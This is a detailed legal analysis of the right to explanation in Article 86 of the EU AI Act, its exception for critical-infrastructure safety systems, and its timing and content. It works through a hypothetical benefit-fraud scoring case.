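# The right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act and its exception for critical infrastructure

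## How the AI Act divides duties between providers, deployers and authorities

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The right does not cover AI safety systems in critical infrastructure, which here means digital networks, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is directly binding in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

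Suppose that in early 2028, a few weeks after the rules on high-risk AI systems begin to apply, a city uses an AI system to score a resident's unemployment benefit claim for fraud risk. The score is high, and a case handler suspends her payments. The same month, an AI safety system on the local gas network infers a leak from pressure readings and cuts off the gas to her building. Under Article 86 she can ask the city what part the score played in its decision and what the main elements of that decision were, unless another EU law already gives her that right. She cannot use Article 86 to get an explanation from the gas company, even if there was no leak and she went four days without heating.

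Both systems are high-risk under the Act, so the difference does not come from their risk classification. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation as high-risk even where a human case handler takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The only gas example on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a tool that predicts when a pipeline will need maintenance. The Commission does not class that tool as high-risk, because separate safety systems keep working without it. The resident's case therefore assumes an AI system that is itself the safeguard. If the company had acted on a maintenance forecast instead, she would still have no claim, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems.

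### Product-safety law with a few rights attached

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* (2025) calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". The EU already regulated products such as toys this way. A manufacturer checks its toy against EU requirements, keeps a technical file, puts a CE mark on the box and may then sell it in all member states. If the toy turns out to be dangerous, national inspectors can order it off the shelves. The Act applies the same model to AI. Under Article 74, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to AI systems, and authorities must read the word "product" in that regulation as including them. Article 79 extends the idea of a dangerous product to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. This extension was necessary because an AI system that scores people for benefits,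 unlike a toy, can discriminate against them.

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the single market. Data protection provides a second legal basis for the rules on some police uses. The opening recitals name the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as an aim, and also cite the risk that differing national AI rules would split the market. A harmonisation law of this kind consists largely of duties on companies and public bodies. Residents benefit if those bodies comply, but seldom hold claims of their own.

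The rights she does have under the Act are in three short articles headed "Remedies". Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to an authority. Article 86 gives the right to explanation. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes the rights in the Act as limited compared with those in other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) is more critical, saying that the Act offers individuals no real redress mechanism and no guarantee of compensation. That is a fair criticism of the Act itself, but the paper greatly overstates the scope of Article 86 when it describes it as covering every individual algorithmic decision. The article covers only some high-risk systems and does not cover the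 gas cut-off.

The legislators stopped there because, according to *Recital 170*, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI systems harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, so someone who loses out on a job or a public benefit may struggle to show unfair treatment, and that existing law does not deal with this well enough. The two positions are compatible if people have remedies but lack the information to use them. The resident could always appeal against the suspension of her benefit, but she may not know what to argue if she does not know about the score or what effect it had.

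### Provider, deployer and authority

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), a paper on explainable AI, identifies two central actors in the Act, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Either can be a company or a public body. In the resident's case, the software firm behind the fraud score is a provider and the city is the deployer. For the leak detector, the manufacturer is a provider and the gas company is the deployer. A city that builds and uses its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer.

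Most of the work falls on the provider, and it falls before anyone uses the system. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks and check the quality of its data;
- draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure;
- give the deployer instructions for use.

Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties than providers have. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authority. It must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. This last duty has no exception for critical infrastructure,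 although a gas company might well argue that the duty doesn't apply when a system closes a valve, because that decision is about equipment and not a person.

A deployer can become a provider. Suppose the city had licensed a general-purpose chatbot, which its supplier never meant for judging benefit claims, and used it to score claimants. Under Article 25, the city would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, because it had changed the system's purpose. The original supplier would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand.

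Article 86 requires the deployer, not the provider, to give the affected person an explanation. The deployer often has to account for a system that it did not build and may not understand well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information is passed along in a hiring case. The company behind a general-purpose model informs the firm that builds the recruitment software, that firm gives instructions to a human resources department, and the department answers the rejected applicant. Information can be lost at any of these steps. As a partial fix, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that the provider supply "explanation cards" with the system, which the deployer would use to write its answer. The idea is sensible, but the Act does not require the cards.

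The third actor is the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems and receives complaints. Every member state must have at least one, and it must act independently. The Act specifies the authority for some fields. For banks and insurers, it is normally the financial supervisor. For police, migration and justice uses, it is either the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain companies directly. Member states generally choose the authority for municipal benefits and gas networks, so two different authorities could handle the resident's two problems.

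### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can become high-risk as part of a product or because of what people use it for.

The product route in Article 6(1) covers an AI system that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if an EU product law listed in Annex I applies to the product and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. A safety component is, roughly, a part that exists to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property.

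The use route is in Article 6(2), which refers to a list in Annex III. The list has eight areas, and within each of them only the uses that it names count. One example from each:

1. **Biometrics:** recognising people's emotions from their faces or voices, where the law permits it.
2. **Critical infrastructure:** a pressure sensor that protects the drinking-water supply.
3. **Education and vocational training:** watching for cheating during exams.
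4. **Employment:** filtering job applications.
5. **Essential services and benefits:** deciding who qualifies for unemployment benefit.
6. **Law enforcement:** judging how reliable a piece of evidence is.
7. **Migration, asylum and border control:** helping officials to examine visa applications.
8. **Justice and democratic processes:** helping a judge to research the law and apply it to the facts.

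A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as translating an application form. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the system that produces the resident's fraud score remains high-risk.

The route matters because Articles 27 and 86 apply only to the uses in Annex III. If the boiler in the resident's flat has its own AI safety control, and that control shuts the boiler down, the system belongs to the product route and she has no right to an explanation under Article 86 there either. The infrastructure exception is therefore one of several limits on the right, though an unusual one. Smuha describes the Annex III systems as stand-alone tools that mainly threaten fundamental rights. Most of the list fits this description, since it covers software that assesses people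 such as pupils, job applicants and suspects. Point 2 is the only entry that uses the term "safety component", which comes from the product route. A leak detector, for example, assesses a pipe, and the result affects the people in the building even though the system need not hold any information about them.

### A duty before use, a right after a decision, and supervision

The Act protects people in three ways that are easy to run together.

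Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system from Annex III. They must work out whom the system could harm and how, and what they will do if the harm occurs. Deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The city has to do this for its fraud score. The gas company does not, because Article 27 makes the same exception for point 2 of Annex III as Article 86. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists privately operated critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses that require no such assessment. That is correct but incomplete, because the exception depends on the area of use, not on ownership, and so also covers a gas network that belongs to the city.

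Article 27 is not strictly a remedy, because nobody can invoke it to have a decision explained or reversed. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists it among the obligations of providers and deployers, away from the articles on remedies, and the assessment goes to an authority rather than to the people the system affects. If the city skipped the assessment, the resident could complain about the omission, but she would learn nothing about her own file. The duty may be easier to extend than the rest of the Act. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum standard, so national authorities may examine a system more strictly before they use it, whereas the duties on providers are the same across the EU and leave no such room.

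After the city has made a decision in her own case, the resident can invoke Article 86 against it herself. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page entitles her only to an explanation. It does not require the city to restore her payments if the city explains its decision badly or the explanation reveals a mistake. For that she needs a benefits appeal or a court, where she can use the explanation.

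The market surveillance authority supervises AI systems, and the exception for critical infrastructure does not limit its powers. Under the consolidated law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has the same powers over the leak detector as over the fraud score. It can demand the provider's documentation and training data and, on a reasoned request, the source code. If it finds a breach, it can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within at most 15 working days. A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain documents about any Annex III system through the market surveillance authority.

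All these powers concern the system, so an order to correct the fraud score would not by itself restart anyone's benefit. The resident can try to get the authority to use them by complaining under Article 85, about the gas cut-off as well as the suspension. She needs grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, though, and losing her gas supply is weak evidence of that. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not oblige it to tell her why her gas was cut off.

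## Who can ask for an explanation, of which decisions, and from when

Article 86(1) is a single sentence with seven conditions, and a person who fails any one of them has no right under it. It applies where:

1. an affected person
2. is subject to a decision
3. that the deployer took
4. on the basis of the output
5. of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, other than those in point 2,
6. the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and
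7. the person considers the impact adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The resident whose benefit the city suspended meets all seven with little room for dispute, provided that the Act already covers the city's system, which depends on dates. Other people will find it harder to show that they meet them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has asked it about Article 86 in two disputes, one over phone bills and one over a road accident. Both cases were still pending in May, according to Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026). Without a ruling, the answers have to come from the Act's wording and from comparable rules in data protection law.

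### The person and the decision

It is unclear whether a company can be an "affected person", because the Act does not define the term. Article 85 gives the right to complain to "any natural or legal person", which suggests that the legislators named companies where they wanted to include them. Companies also have no health to protect. But they do have some fundamental rights, such as property and a fair trial, and AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an early analysis of the article, counts companies among those who might need the right. The question has limited importance because most of Annex III concerns assessments of human beings. The entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons, so a company that a bank turns down for a loan has no right to an explanation even if "person" includes companies. A company could have a claim if a judge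 used AI to research the facts and the law and then ruled against it, because its right to a fair trial would be at stake and the wording does not rule the claim out.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, has an AI system rank them and invites the top twenty to interview. Nobody opens the file of the woman ranked 212th, so the employer could argue that it never took a decision about her. The better view is that it did when it chose to read only the top twenty, because that choice turned her rank into a rejection. Article 26 supports this view, because its duty to inform people covers systems that make decisions as well as systems that assist with them, so a decision under the Act does not require a human to consider the individual. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* likewise treats all the applicants as affected persons. Since no human read her file, the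 decision may also count as solely automated, in which case data protection law may give her the explanation instead.

Suppose the city's fraud system produces unusually high scores for benefit claimants on one street, and the city stops payments to all forty of them until inspectors have visited. The heading of Article 86 refers to individual decision-making, and the decision must affect "that person", but neither phrase requires a decision unique to one claimant. Each of the forty loses a payment, so each can ask for an explanation. A neighbour who claims no benefits cannot, even if the inspections bother her, because the city has made no decision about her. It is less clear who can ask when a measure involves no decision about a particular person, such as sending more inspectors to the district, because Article 86 contains no test for when a measure about a place becomes a decision about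 the people who live there. Infrastructure raises the same difficulty, since a gas company usually cuts off a building or a street.

### The deployer and the output

The decision must be the deployer's own, which leaves a gap when one organisation runs the system and another takes the decision. For example, a credit agency might use AI to score a loan applicant, and a bank that receives only the score might refuse the loan. The agency is a deployer but did not take the decision, and the bank may not be a deployer because it does not use the system under its own authority.

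The Court of Justice considered this arrangement under the GDPR in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court held that a German credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where the recipient "draws strongly on" it. Applying the same reasoning to Article 86 would make the agency answerable for the score. The applicant would then learn how the agency used its system, but not why the bank gave the score so much weight. A court could instead treat the bank as a deployer that uses the system through the agency, which would give the applicant a fuller answer but stretch the definition of a deployer.

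In the Bulgarian accident case, too, one person uses the system and another decides. An expert in a dispute between two insurers prepared his report for the court with software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data he enters. The Sofia court asks whether such software is high-risk under the entry on the administration of justice, and how fully the expert must account for it. EU Law Radar thinks the software falls outside the literal wording, because the entry covers systems for judicial authorities and an expert is not one. It also observes that the same errors can end up in the judgment whoever runs the software. Even if the Court of Justice read the entry more broadly, Article 86 would remain an awkward fit, because the judge who makes the decision does not use the system.

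The decision must also be based on the system's output, though it need not rest on it alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI recommendation. If the employee does not simply rubber-stamp the recommendation, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply, but Article 86 can. AlgoSoc considers this broader coverage much of the article's value, since it includes systems whose role in a decision ranges from advisory to fully determinative. How much weight the output must have had is less certain. Recital 171, which explains the article but is not binding, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the legislators left that word out of Article 86 itself.

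If the system rates a claimant as low risk and a caseworker suspends his benefit anyway after a tip-off, the claimant probably has no right under Article 86, because the decision went against the output. In another case, the caseworker opens a file because the score is high, finds undeclared income and suspends the benefit for that reason. The city can argue that the income was the ground for the decision and that the score only prompted the check. If "mainly" is the test, the argument may succeed. It is weaker on the wording of the article, because nobody would have looked at the file without the score, and the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure. Neither claimant can tell from the city's letter how the score was used, so both have to ask. If the city replies that it disregarded the score, it has already explained much of what the system did.

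### Significant effects and adverse impact

Whether a decision is significant enough is an objective question. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, and AlgoSoc expects courts to give it the same meaning in both laws. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities adds that an effect can be significant because it lasts, or because it excludes or discriminates against someone. Suspending a benefit is clearly significant enough, and it has legal effects in any case. A request for one more payslip probably is not, unless payments stop in the meantime.

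Article 86 requires only that the person "consider" the impact adverse. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calls this test "unusually claimant-friendly". AlgoSoc gives the condition a stricter purpose, which is to spare deployers from explaining systems that hardly affect anyone, such as software for indexing or searching documents. The wording supports Mahale's reading, and the significance test already excludes trivial effects. The European Commission's page for the article summarises the two tests as one, a significant impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, but this summary has no legal force.

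The claimant must connect the impact to health, safety or a fundamental right, which is rarely difficult for the uses in Annex III. The woman in 212th place could cite the right to non-discrimination if she suspects that career breaks lowered applicants' ranks. She does not have to prove this first, because she would need the explanation to find out. The applicant who got the job and is only curious about her rank has no claim.

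### Systems outside Annex III and the Article 6(3) filter

Many automated decisions fall outside Article 86 because they do not involve an AI system listed in Annex III. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a telecoms company suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer replies that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86(1). The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) include whether he may learn which algorithm produced his invoices. A bill has legal effects, and he clearly considers it adverse. But Annex III does not list billing, and a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to generate its output. The exception for critical infrastructure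 would not block his request, even though the company runs a digital network, because billing software is not a safety component.

The Sofia court later sent a second set of questions in the same dispute. The Court of Justice rejected them as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 because they came with too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). Its order therefore does not interpret Article 86.

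A system in a listed area can still escape high-risk status, and with it Article 86, through the filter in Article 6(3). It must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also do at least one of four things:

- **Perform a narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
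- **Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete**, such as polishing the language of a finished letter.
- **Detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them**, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marking, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- **Prepare for an assessment**, such as translating the documents in a file.

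The provider decides whether one of the four exemptions applies, and the market surveillance authority supervises that decision. AlgoSoc calls the exemptions possible "devils in disguise", because operators may claim them for systems that ought to count as high-risk. This is less of a concern for systems that profile people, which cannot use the exemptions. Ranking applicants on their work history is normally profiling, so the ranking tool remains high-risk, as does the fraud score.

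The filter matters more for tools that are less directly involved in the decision. Suppose a program converts CVs into a standard form and drops an applicant's foreign degree, and the recruiter then rejects her for lacking a degree. If the provider has classed the program as a narrow procedural tool, the employer will reply that Article 86 does not apply, even though the program's error caused the rejection.

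The provider's classification should not be final. Article 6(3) sets objective criteria, so a court could find that the program was high-risk, and the market surveillance authority can investigate a wrong classification. Recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, that national authorities can request it and that the system must appear in an EU database. But the same regulation shortened the database entry. The provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds, so the rejected applicant has less information with which to challenge the classification.

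Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the product promotes them. For example, a vendor whose contract forbids use in recruitment but whose brochure shows the tool ranking job applicants would still be selling a high-risk system.

### Whether the right already applies

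Suppose an employer rejects the woman in 212th place in December 2026. Under Article 113, which Holistic AI's *Entry into Force and Application* reproduces as amended, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article sets another date. It sets later dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Except for Article 6(5), on the Commission's classification guidelines, these sections apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product route. Article 113 sets no later date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

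Mahale concludes that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. The structure of Article 113 supports this. The legislators set separate dates for some individual provisions, including Article 78 on confidentiality, which is also in Chapter IX, but not for Article 86, even when they rewrote the timetable in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment did not change the general application date, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone. The reasons for postponing other provisions also apply poorly to Article 86. Recital 40 of the amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities, but an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant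 how it used a ranking.

The contrary argument is that Article 86 has no effect yet because no ranking tool is legally a "high-risk AI system". A system in a listed area gets that status through Article 6(2), which is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not yet apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, supports this argument because it describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed.

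Annex III already exists, and anyone can look up whether recruitment is on it, but the legislators can hardly have wanted the list to apply without the filter in Article 6(3), which they also postponed. Without the filter, an employer would have to explain decisions based on a simple CV converter in 2026, but would no longer have to from December 2027, when the stricter regime begins.

For most people, the dispute makes no practical difference because of Article 111(2). Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended wording, which covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III". The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The paragraph expressly preserves Article 5, the list of prohibited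 practices, but does not mention Article 86. Any system that an employer uses in December 2026 is in service before 2 December 2027. The applicant therefore cannot demand an explanation under the Act, either because the ranking tool already counts as high-risk and Article 111(2) exempts the employer, or because it does not yet count and Article 86 does not cover it.

She could first reply that "the date of application of Chapter III" is ambiguous, because parts of the chapter have applied since August 2025, and an earlier date would exempt fewer systems. However, Recital 39 of the amending regulation ties the exemption to the date on which the "relevant provisions" apply, which in her case can only sensibly mean 2 December 2027. She could also argue that the exemption is about redesigning and certifying products, the burdens that Recital 39 discusses, and that answering a letter requires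 neither. This second argument is stronger, but the exemption's wording excludes the application of "this Regulation", not just some of its chapters. Even if she won, the employer might have little to tell her. As Mahale points out, the duties to keep logs and technical documentation do not apply until December 2027, so nobody has to hold the records that a detailed answer would draw on.

The 2026 amendment also exempted more systems. Article 111(2) originally exempted only those placed on the market before 2 August 2026. The European Commission's draft guidelines still give that date because the Commission wrote them before the amendment became law. The amendment moved the cutoff sixteen months later, to 2 December 2027, so a tool launched in September 2026 now counts as old, when it would have counted as new under the original text.

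### Older systems after 2 December 2027

For a private deployer, the exemption has no end date. Suppose a software firm first sells a ranking tool in March 2027, and a supermarket chain starts using it in May. In February 2028 the chain rejects an applicant based on the tool's ranking. She has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and if the tool never changes, an applicant the chain rejects in 2035 won't have one either. In June 2029 a second chain buys the same tool. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market, so the second chain is exempt too, even though it bought the tool eighteen months after the high-risk rules began to apply. In January 2030 the firm replaces the ranking model with one that also scores video interviews. That is very probably a significant change in design, so applicants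 whom either chain rejects using the new version can ask for an explanation.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. A tool from March 2027 never went through that check, so there is nothing to compare a change with. Retraining the model on another year of applications might or might not count as a significant change. Firms often update this kind of software, so the exemption may be short-lived in practice. But firms that want to keep it have a reason to avoid large changes and to release any redesign already under way before 2 December 2027.

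The same exemption applies to public authorities, but only until 2 August 2030. Suppose the city put its fraud-scoring system into service in October 2026 and has not changed the design since. If it suspends the resident's benefit in February 2028, she cannot use Article 86. She could do so then only if the system had first come onto the market or into service on or after 2 December 2027, or had changed significantly since that date. If the city suspends her benefit on 5 August 2030, the system's age no longer prevents her from using Article 86.

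The 2030 deadline covers providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities", so it depends on the system's intended purpose, not simply on who uses it. Suppose the city hires its gardeners with the same ranking tool as the supermarkets, and the vendor marketed the tool to public employers as well. The city must then comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, the supermarkets would have to meet the same deadline, because they also deploy a system intended for public authorities. The legislators probably did not intend this, but an applicant could argue it.

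A decision can also come before a deadline and the request for an explanation after it. Say the city suspends the benefit on 10 July 2030, and payments are still on hold when the resident asks for an explanation in August. In the accident case, which EU Law Radar lists as pending, the Sofia court has asked a closely related question, whether the Act applies to legal relationships that began before it became applicable but still have effects afterwards. The Court of Justice usually applies new rules to the future effects of an existing situation but not to situations that have already become final. On that approach, the resident has a fair argument for an explanation as long as the suspension lasts, but she would have none if the city had permanently refused the benefit in 2029.

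## What a clear and meaningful explanation has to contain

Anyone who meets the conditions of Article 86 can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure that led to the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act does not define either of these. *Recital 171*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, reproduces the legislators' only further hint, that the explanation should provide a basis on which people can exercise their rights.

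The resident whose benefit the city suspended can serve as a test case. The figures here are invented, and the example assumes that the city's system is new enough for Article 86 to cover it. The city's model starts every claim at a score of 0.30. It adds 0.22 to hers for two address changes, 0.15 for irregular income and 0.07 for household size, which gives 0.74. The threshold for review is 0.70, so a caseworker opens her file and suspends the benefit.

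### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

*Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social ministry (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), considers the AI system's role the easier of the two to explain. It defines the role as what people and machines each contributed. The deployer has to explain at what stage and for what purpose it used the system, how far the output determined the result, how much freedom people had to depart from the output, and whether they did so in this case. The city would explain that the system selected the resident's claim for review but could not suspend it, and would describe what the caseworker did next.

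Deployers will be most tempted to be vague about what the caseworker did. "A member of staff made the final decision" is true whether that person spent an hour on the file or just clicked "confirm". According to EU Law Radar, the Sofia court in the Bulgarian accident case has asked whether an expert satisfies Article 86 if he has verified the AI's result using his professional skills and experience. Being told this should not be enough, because a person who learns only that an expert checked the result does not know what it is based on and so cannot challenge it.

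The meaning of "main elements" is less clear, and the drafting history supports both a broad and a narrow reading. The European Parliament's version, which Hospes and colleagues reproduce, covered "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data". In the final text, the legislators replaced "parameters" with "elements" and left out the input data. Hospes and colleagues read "elements" as the wider word, because parameters are technical. They argue that people are still entitled to the input data, since nobody can contest a decision without knowing which facts went into it. The resident, for example, cannot point out that she moved only once unless she learns that the city counted two moves. But the legislators did delete the reference to input data, and a court might tell her to use her right of access under the GDPR instead. Hospes and colleagues reply that input data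 is not always personal data. That is true, but her address history clearly is personal data, so their reply does not help her.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an explanation must include the weights given to each input. Hospes and colleagues cite Philipp Hacker's view that Article 86 does not generally entitle people to know which inputs influenced an output most, unless those inputs are main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues would include the weights, because they can reveal discrimination. The disagreement matters if the caseworker gets only a list of claims to review and never sees the scores. On Hacker's view, the city could then argue that the figures 0.22, 0.15 and 0.07 were not part of the decision and leave them out. The resident would not learn that household size counted against her, even though that factor may disadvantage some ethnic minorities. Hospes and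 colleagues' view fits the purpose in Recital 171 better. Germany's top civil court has already held under data protection law that the credit agency SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

It is much less plausible that Article 86 gives people a right to the algorithm itself, a possibility raised by the Sofia court's questions in the phone-bill case. The article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and code would rarely help anyway. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that even the source code, weights and training data would not give people knowledge they could act on.

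*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a business manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center from the same Austrian project, instead asks for a rough description of how the system works. Its checklist also includes the person's data, the main criteria and their weight, and the effects of the decision on the person. The manual is not binding and in places goes further than the wording of Article 86, which does not mention effects. But its rule of thumb is sensible: the more serious the expected harm, the more the deployer has to explain. A household may depend on its benefit for food and rent, so the city owes the resident a fairly full explanation.

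### Explaining a system, a score and a decision

The city could describe in general terms what data its system uses, what it predicts and how often it is wrong, but every claimant would get the same description. It could also explain why this resident scored 0.74, which would require her own data. Neither explanation would cover why the caseworker suspended her benefit. Because the 0.70 threshold only triggers a review, even a complete explanation of the score would only show why somebody opened her file. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, so explaining the score is not enough.

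The cause of the suspension may also differ from its legal justification. The causal explanation is that the claimant's two house moves raised the score, the score led to a review, and during the review the caseworker noticed that two documents gave different addresses. A legal justification consists of the rule that lets the city suspend a benefit and the facts that satisfy the rule. Moving house twice helped to cause the suspension but does not justify it. The city may also have a valid legal ground that the caseworker would never have discovered if the model had not flagged the claimant on a discriminatory basis.

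### A poor answer and an adequate one

Here is a poor answer to the resident's request:

> We use an AI system to help us assess claims. It analyses a range of information, including address history, income and household composition, and it found irregularities in your file. A trained caseworker then made the final decision in line with our procedures.

Most of this is true, but she cannot tell from it what the irregularities were, whether the caseworker did more than confirm the score, or what she could send the city to get her payments back. It is also misleading, because the model calculated that her file resembles those of people who committed fraud and did not find anything wrong in the file itself.

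An adequate answer would be longer:

> Our system scores every claim for fraud risk, and a caseworker reviews each claim that scores 0.70 or more. On 3 February your claim scored 0.74, and we reviewed it for that reason alone. The system cannot suspend a benefit. The caseworker saw your score and the factors behind it, and she could have closed the review without taking action. Every claim starts at 0.30. The system added 0.22 because we have recorded two changes of address in the past twelve months, 0.15 because your earnings from casual work varied from month to month, and 0.07 because five people live in your household. If we had recorded only one change of address, you would have scored 0.63 and we would not have reviewed your claim. A high score means that your file resembles past cases of fraud, but we did not treat it as proof. On 21 February the caseworker suspended your payments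 because the address on your tenancy agreement differs from the one in the population register, and you had not answered our letter of 7 February asking which is correct. Under the benefit rules, we can suspend payments while we cannot confirm where a claimant lives. We will resume them when you send proof of your address.

She can now check whether the city counted one move as two, since the second "change" may be a clerk's correction of a misspelt street name. She can also check whether the city sent its letter to her old flat, which would explain why she never answered. She might also ask a lawyer whether the city may count household size at all.

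The sentence about one address change fewer is a counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have happened if one fact had been different. Each move added 0.11, so taking one away gives 0.63. The counterfactual is useful for checking whether a mistake mattered, although it is useless as advice for the future because she cannot undo a move. If the second change was a spelling correction, the city should not have reviewed her claim at that point. She may still lose her appeal because the two documents do give different addresses. National law determines whether a mistaken review makes the suspension itself unlawful.

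### Where the city finds the facts

No single source contains everything in the adequate answer.

| What the city has to know | Where it can look |
|---|---|
| What a score means and how reliable it is | The provider's instructions for use |
| The score of 0.74, its date and the model version | The system's logs |
| The amounts 0.22, 0.15 and 0.07 | The software, if the provider built in a breakdown |
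| The 0.70 threshold and what it triggers | The city's own settings and procedures |
| Why the caseworker suspended the benefit | The caseworker's notes |

Article 13 governs what the provider must supply. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. "Where applicable", they must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider that built no such capability could argue that it has nothing to describe. The general duty of transparency is a good reply, but it does not specify how much detail the software must show about a single score.

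The provider's transparency duty also does not fully match the deployer's duty to explain. Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to comply with Section 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Parliament's draft had connected the two by requiring an explanation "pursuant to Article 13(1)". Hospes and colleagues note that the legislators dropped this reference, but they maintain that the connection survives in practice, since a deployer cannot explain a system that it does not understand. They are right in practice, but a provider can now comply with Article 13 as written without giving the deployer all the information it needs to explain a decision to the person affected.

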